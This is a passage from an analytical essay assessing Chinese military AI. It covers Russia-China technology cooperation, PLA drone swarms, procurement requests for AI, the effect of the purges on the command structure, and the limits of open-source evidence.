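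Bendett and Kania gave reasons to doubt the official enthusiasm for cooperation between Russia and China. Russia had just accused the head of an Arctic research academy of passing secrets about submarine detection to Chinese intelligence. Investigators had also accused a senior Russian officer of supplying the army with Chinese equipment relabelled as Russian. Language barriers slowed joint research, and Chinese scientists still worked far more with Americans than with Russians. China produced 38 times as many patents as Russia, so Russia risked becoming a junior partner and resenting it. Bendett and Kania still expected cooperation to deepen, but as a partnership of convenience short of an alliance.

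Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the imbalance much larger. T2COM (2026), a US Army command, cites an estimate by Ukraine's foreign intelligence chief that Chinese firms now supply about four-fifths of the most important electronics in Russia's drones. A Chinese company has also reportedly worked with a Russian arms maker to design and build the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that China has received advanced Russian missile, air-defence and electronic-warfare technology in return.

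China also gains from Russia's experience of fighting with drones. In *Russia and China's Grand Strategy*, Wishnick considers this experience a large part of why Russia has become more valuable to Beijing. *Shooting Starlink* (Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026), published in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, describes leaked papers from secret meetings between the two militaries. The papers point to a trade of Russian combat experience for Chinese technology and to a joint plan for defeating the Starlink satellite network.

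The most detailed recent assessment is Maggard's *A Marriage of Convenience?* (2026), a report for the research group C4ADS. Russian arms sales to China have fallen as China's own industry has improved, but cooperation on components, design and research has continued and in some areas grown. In one of Maggard's cases, Splav, a Russian maker of rocket artillery, works with Norinco, a Chinese state arms firm, on systems that launch drones from rocket launchers. Cooperation on automating unmanned systems is less advanced. Maggard treats it as long-term and finds it mainly in contacts between academics, including joint papers by Chinese defence specialists and people at Russian universities.

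Maggard also finds that Beijing appears to hold back when a project does not serve its own technological ambitions, because it needs Western markets and technology more than it needs Russia. Bendett and Kania expected something similar. In November 2026, Russia's head of military-technical cooperation said the two countries were moving from arms supplies to joint technology, and the fields given in Sputnik Arabic's *مسؤول عسكري روسي* (2026) were space, missile defence and the navy. The PLA seems to get useful combat lessons and weapons engineering from Russia, but little AI.

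### Autonomous weapons: displayed, tested, fielded

Knowing who supplies the PLA does not establish what its machines can do. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) concluded that outsiders could not judge the maturity of China's autonomous weapons "with high confidence" or say whether the PLA had fielded any. The PLA's dictionary defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that any weapon in service fully met this definition.

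It is hard to tell how autonomous China's weapons are, partly because a drone that flies itself looks the same as one that a person flies by remote control. China also publishes few technical details, and some of what it discloses may be meant to mislead. Kania still found a good deal of activity. The army had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and the navy had used an underwater glider in exercises in the South China Sea. The air force already operated the GJ-1 and GJ-2 attack drones, which had limited autonomy that engineers could extend.

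China's diplomacy did little to clarify its intentions. In 2018 its delegation at the United Nations supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning on their own in unexpected ways. No military seems to want such a weapon, so the ban would not restrict Chinese programmes.

The best-documented recent programme is Atlas, a drone swarm made by CETC. Its launch vehicle, the Swarm-2, holds 48 drones and first appeared as an exhibit at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *China Tests Drone Swarm System Capable of 100 UAVs*. In March 2026 state television broadcast a demonstration of the whole system, including command and support vehicles. Al Defaiya's *China Unveils 96-Unit Autonomous Kill Chain Drone Swarm with 3-Second Launch Speed* (2026) describes a sequence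 from reconnaissance and target selection to the strike.

CETC says one person can control 96 of these drones, enough to fill two launchers. Its engineers also claimed on state television that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds this somewhat more believable because Chinese civilian companies have made similar claims about swarms, but those are also manufacturers' claims. The broadcast is good evidence that Atlas has moved from exhibit to working demonstration, but it does not show that any PLA unit has the system, and it is poor evidence of how the swarm would perform if an enemy jammed its signals, moved the targets or shot at the launchers.

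The evidence for drones in service is stronger, but these are less ambitious designs. The Rocket Force has flown the TB-001 on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Narang (2025), an Indian brigadier, makes the most far-reaching claims. He writes that the PLA has announced a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter that controls four or more drones. He adds that the Western Theatre Command, which faces India, has received some of the PLA's most advanced unmanned systems and has practised using them with crewed aircraft and vehicles on the Tibetan plateau. If he is right, the PLA has moved this kind of teamwork from research to exercises, though the crews could still be making most of the decisions.

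More than five years after Kania's paper, Nouwens (2025) judged in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders still could not accurately measure how far the PLA had built AI into its forces, though they could observe it in unmanned systems. A TB-001 flying near Japan shows that the PLA uses a drone from a company outside the state sector, but not how much of the flying or target searching the drone does without a person.

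## How far can assessments of Chinese military AI be trusted?

Outsiders can say with some confidence what the PLA wants from AI, because its leaders, theorists and buyers publish a lot about it. But outsiders have far less evidence of what the PLA's AI systems can do, and some of their best sources are disappearing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table starts with the evidence that comes closest to showing a working capability.

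| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exercises and operations | What units practise, and with what equipment | Observers can rarely tell how much the software does |
| Contract awards | What the PLA agreed to pay for | The product may arrive late, fail or go unused |
| Requests for proposals | What the PLA wants to buy | No company may be able to supply it |
| Articles in restricted journals | What military theorists propose to one another | A proposal may never become a plan |
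| Articles in the PLA Daily | What the military establishment lets authors argue in public | Debate and propaganda are hard to tell apart |
| Leaders' guidance | What the party has ordered | It gives few details of methods or progress |
| Private books | What the author thinks | Foreign readers may mistake it for policy |

Leaders' guidance is the best evidence of intentions. Xi's 2017 call to speed up intelligentization was an instruction to the whole PLA, an authority that newspaper articles lack. But little guidance is available. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had deliberately left the term vague.

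Analysts therefore turn to what PLA authors write, and can easily give an article more authority than it has. Dahm warned against treating debate in the PLA Daily as orders. Takagi gave the example of *Unrestricted Warfare*, a private book that foreign readers mistook for China's strategy. An article in a restricted journal, like the one that set out the Taipei concept, deserves more attention because its authors are writing for colleagues, but it is still a proposal.

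Open research journals are more candid than newspapers about technical problems. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed obstacles, including poor military data, weak testing standards, and communications that might not survive intense fighting. Only 20 of the 59 came from people at PLA institutions, and Bresnick warns that the other authors may not have known about secret work. Because criticizing the PLA openly can damage a career, he counted a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that China lacked it. This is reasonable, but it may treat some ordinary advice as evidence of weakness.

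Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, published in War on the Rocks, that authoritative books on PLA doctrine are becoming scarce or out of date. He finds recent PLA Daily articles either vague about how the PLA would use new technology in war or full of political jargon. In February 2025, China's internet regulator restricted what people may publish about weapons tests, drills, deployments and the organization of units. Those rules cover the exercises outsiders could learn most from. Morris wants the US government to make its translations of foreign military publications public again.

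An analyst can partly make up for these weaknesses by following one idea through several kinds of evidence. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), for example, traces how the PLA turns Chinese analysts' lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, purchases and changes in its forces.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected the largest recent body of evidence, more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In these notices, the PLA describes what it wants to buy and invites bids. The researchers translated them with a language model and then read a large number themselves.

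The requests are often specific. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another is for a library of material for making deepfakes, with text in at least ten languages. Many concern finding submarines and other undersea objects. The PLA also wants software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data.

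In March 2026 the same researchers made their case to a wider audience in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026). According to Lim's summary, they argue that intelligentization is further along than most observers assume. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that they found the breadth and pace of the experiments remarkable. They expect the PLA to learn quickly from these experiments even if individual systems fail.

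The requests support this as a claim about experimentation. Most have small budgets and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes. None is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues write that the documents cannot be used to determine whether anyone produced a workable system that the PLA adopted. The same centre's study of contract awards found only 2,857 AI-related notices for the same two years. The PLA may not publish every award, so the difference between requests and awards is not a failure rate, but it is a good reason not to count requests as purchases.

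Other researchers also cannot easily check the work. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. They tended to include doubtful requests, such as those for satellite-tracking "algorithms" that might have involved AI or only orbital mechanics. They sensibly declined to count requests by technology or task, so their report shows the range of what the PLA wants but not how much it wants each thing.

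### Can AI make up for weak officers?

Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA is interested in decision aids because it sees them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This explanation has become known as the substitution thesis. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that China's leaders do not fully trust their own chain of command. Its authors fear that the PLA may use AI in place of officers they call "weak and inexperienced", and so misread an adversary's signals in a crisis.

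A request for planning software shows that the PLA wants the software, but not why. Some evidence of the reason comes from the PLA itself, which has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers. The term refers to officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected, according to a RAND study by Wang and colleagues. Decision aids could plausibly help with all five.

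Lim's August 2026 essay replies to this thesis. It opens with the PLA Daily's repeated promise that human commanders will keep the final say, then turns to the purges. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to serve under him on the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection, remained by August. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

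Xi could fill the commission at a single party meeting. Lim infers that he either accepts the damage in exchange for loyalty or now runs the PLA through his personal staff and regards the commission as ceremonial. Other War on the Rocks contributors disagree about the consequences. In Lim's summary, Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when new commanders may be better qualified but less able to restrain Xi. Rob Pierce expects scripted exercises and inflated reports of readiness. Christopher Nye expects Xi to make decisions with little idea of the PLA's real condition. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes a finding more reassuring for Beijing, that the PLA was still progressing towards its 2027 goals despite the purges. The Pentagon published it a month before the announcement about Zhang and Liu.

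To find out what the PLA says about AI and command, Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly assigned the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human.

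Lim found almost no support for letting AI replace commanders. The articles describe machines that sort data, draft options and save time, while a human decides. The usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and operational arguments of this kind outnumber references to party control by more than 20 to one. Lim cautions that an officer can use professional language to defend a political position, including his own. Dahm was already reading Chinese articles in 2020 that told analysts to keep humans in the dominant role.

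Most of the growth in these assertions of the commander's authority reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. The newspaper ran 45 of them in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while articles mentioning AI rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. If the assertions had only kept pace with AI coverage, there would have been about 117 in 2025, so the growth in coverage accounts for two-thirds of the increase. Articles about AI and command roughly tripled, and by that measure coverage accounts for about five-sixths. The share of AI articles that affirm the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim can fairly say that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message, but his figures do not show that editors are emphasizing it much more.

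Keyword searches can also miss what an article as a whole proposes. Lim says his counts measure how often a framing appears, and he offers the data on request, but he does not report how often the search was wrong. At least one PLA Daily article does not fit his account well. In the January 2025 article, quoted by Wang and colleagues, two writers from an air defence brigade describe a system that assigns targets to weapons and closes the kill chain "autonomously". Such articles may be rare, but this one shows that the newspaper's editors do not exclude the idea.

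A more serious difficulty for Lim's argument is that the substitution thesis could hold even if the PLA keeps its commanders. A weak officer could approve whatever plan the software ranks first and still hold the final authority described in the PLA Daily. Lim's evidence counts strongly against the claim that the PLA openly plans to replace commanders, but less strongly against the claim that it hopes software will make poor commanders adequate, which is closer to what the Georgetown researchers wrote.

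The dates also count against Lim's suggestion that Xi is betting on AI to repair the damage from the purges. The government's 2017 national plan called for AI to support command decisions, and the Georgetown requests come from 2023 and 2024, before Zhang and Liu fell. The PLA could be buying decision aids because of its long-standing complaints about its officers, or because other armed forces are buying them. The purges may have increased a need that already existed.

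### False reports as training data

Lim's second argument is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. This would hold even if every PLA officer welcomed AI. If the PLA trains AI on those reports, or feeds them into a decision aid, the software will reproduce the falsehoods and make them look objective. Xi would then unknowingly be relying on the officers he distrusts. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) had already pointed out that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Lim adds the purges as a motive and explains how the false information could enter the PLA's own software.

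The danger varies by system. Lim thinks it is greatest for decision aids that use readiness assessments, personnel records and logistics data, because people write those. A system that finds ships in satellite images or submarines in sonar recordings learns mainly from sensor data, which officers have not altered out of fear. Sensor-based systems have other problems. PLA researchers described by Wang and colleagues complain that they lack real data for underwater work and complex air combat, and worry that an enemy could deceive their systems with fake signals.

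Lim gives no example of a PLA system that has learned from false reports, so his argument is a prediction. Some of the decision aids in the Georgetown requests would be less exposed to false reports than he implies, because they would draw on foreign news and social media. Logistics is a better place to look for the problem. Wang and colleagues found several PLA units already using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists fabricated logistics and maintenance records among the possible effects of corruption in the PLA. An AI system trained on false maintenance logs would be worse at predicting when engines will fail. But automated stock counts might make warehouse records harder to falsify.

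Lim also checked whether PLA authors discuss this danger. About 340 articles connect AI with training data or data quality, and the yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Authors warn, for instance, that a model trained on skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets. The newspaper also covers dishonest reporting. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim searched in several ways but found no article that connects political pressure to misreport with the quality of the data military AI would use.

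Mentions of fabrication may have jumped because the newspaper was publicizing new rules rather than because officers were fabricating more. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The rules are better evidence that the leadership regards false reporting as a real problem.

Lim considers two explanations for the missing connection. PLA experts may not have noticed it, or they may know that they cannot blame the chairman's purges in the chairman's own newspaper. He bases his argument on the second, though he says open sources cannot show which is true. He also argues that an army cannot address what it cannot discuss where it "thinks aloud". This is too strong, because the PLA has restricted journals and classified channels, and the disciplinary rules show that it can act against false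 reporting without a public debate about AI.

Other studies show that a topic's apparent absence can depend on which publications are examined. Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications from 2024 and 2025 about the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The earlier articles Bresnick reviewed did express that concern, but many were written by people outside the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in the subject, leave it to civilians or discuss it only in restricted journals.

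### Would AI change the outcome of a war?

In May 2022 Stephenson and Fedasiuk judged that if the United States and China fought a large war within the decade, AI would probably not determine its outcome. They thought it would still help the PLA, since machine learning could, for example, find flaws in American computer networks or adjust jamming as an enemy's radar signals changed. Because they based their assessment on China's military investments, they expected AI to help more with munitions, maintenance and logistics than with psychological operations.

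They were just as sceptical about the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors of every service in one network, because many operators still struggled to log in to their separate computer systems. They also expected AI to create new weaknesses on both sides, and wanted American researchers to look for inputs that would make Chinese models fail.

Stephenson and Fedasiuk's expectation about logistics has held up well. Wang and colleagues found reports of AI in use in PLA logistics, training and education, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines, though they cite a state television report from January 2026 of researchers testing software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. Stephenson and Fedasiuk's broader judgement is harder to apply today because they wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and the PLA has since asked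 for systems built on large language models, including DeepSeek's.

The RAND study also has limits. Wang and colleagues chose their 16 journals by following leads from one to another, and could often read only an abstract. They could not tell which articles had influenced the PLA. They also warn that Chinese news reports may leave out weaknesses inconvenient to the party, so the many published stories about smart warehouses may make the results look better than they were.

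*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) explains that PLA specialists disagree about whether the Chinese military can carry out modern operations at all. Jones and colleagues stress the PLA's difficulties. They interviewed military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, many of whom had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports their point that China last fought a major war nearly 50 years ago, against Vietnam, and did relatively badly.

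Jones and colleagues argue that good equipment does not guarantee an effective force. Each PLA unit has both a commander and a political commissar, who might disagree or hesitate in battle, and the purges have removed many experienced commanders. The services would probably struggle to fight together in a major war. The authors set out to find weaknesses because they think most studies focus on the PLA's strengths, so their assessment is not a balanced estimate of the whole force. They also say that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

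Their findings help explain what the Georgetown researchers found the PLA trying to buy. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, and the PLA has published many requests for AI that can detect submarines. They also doubt that the PLA could quickly find and strike targets it had not planned for, which PLA authors hope AI will make possible. A request can therefore be evidence of a present weakness as well as a future strength. To learn whether the software has begun to close these gaps, analysts would need to see PLA crews use it against an opponent who moves, hides and jams their signals.
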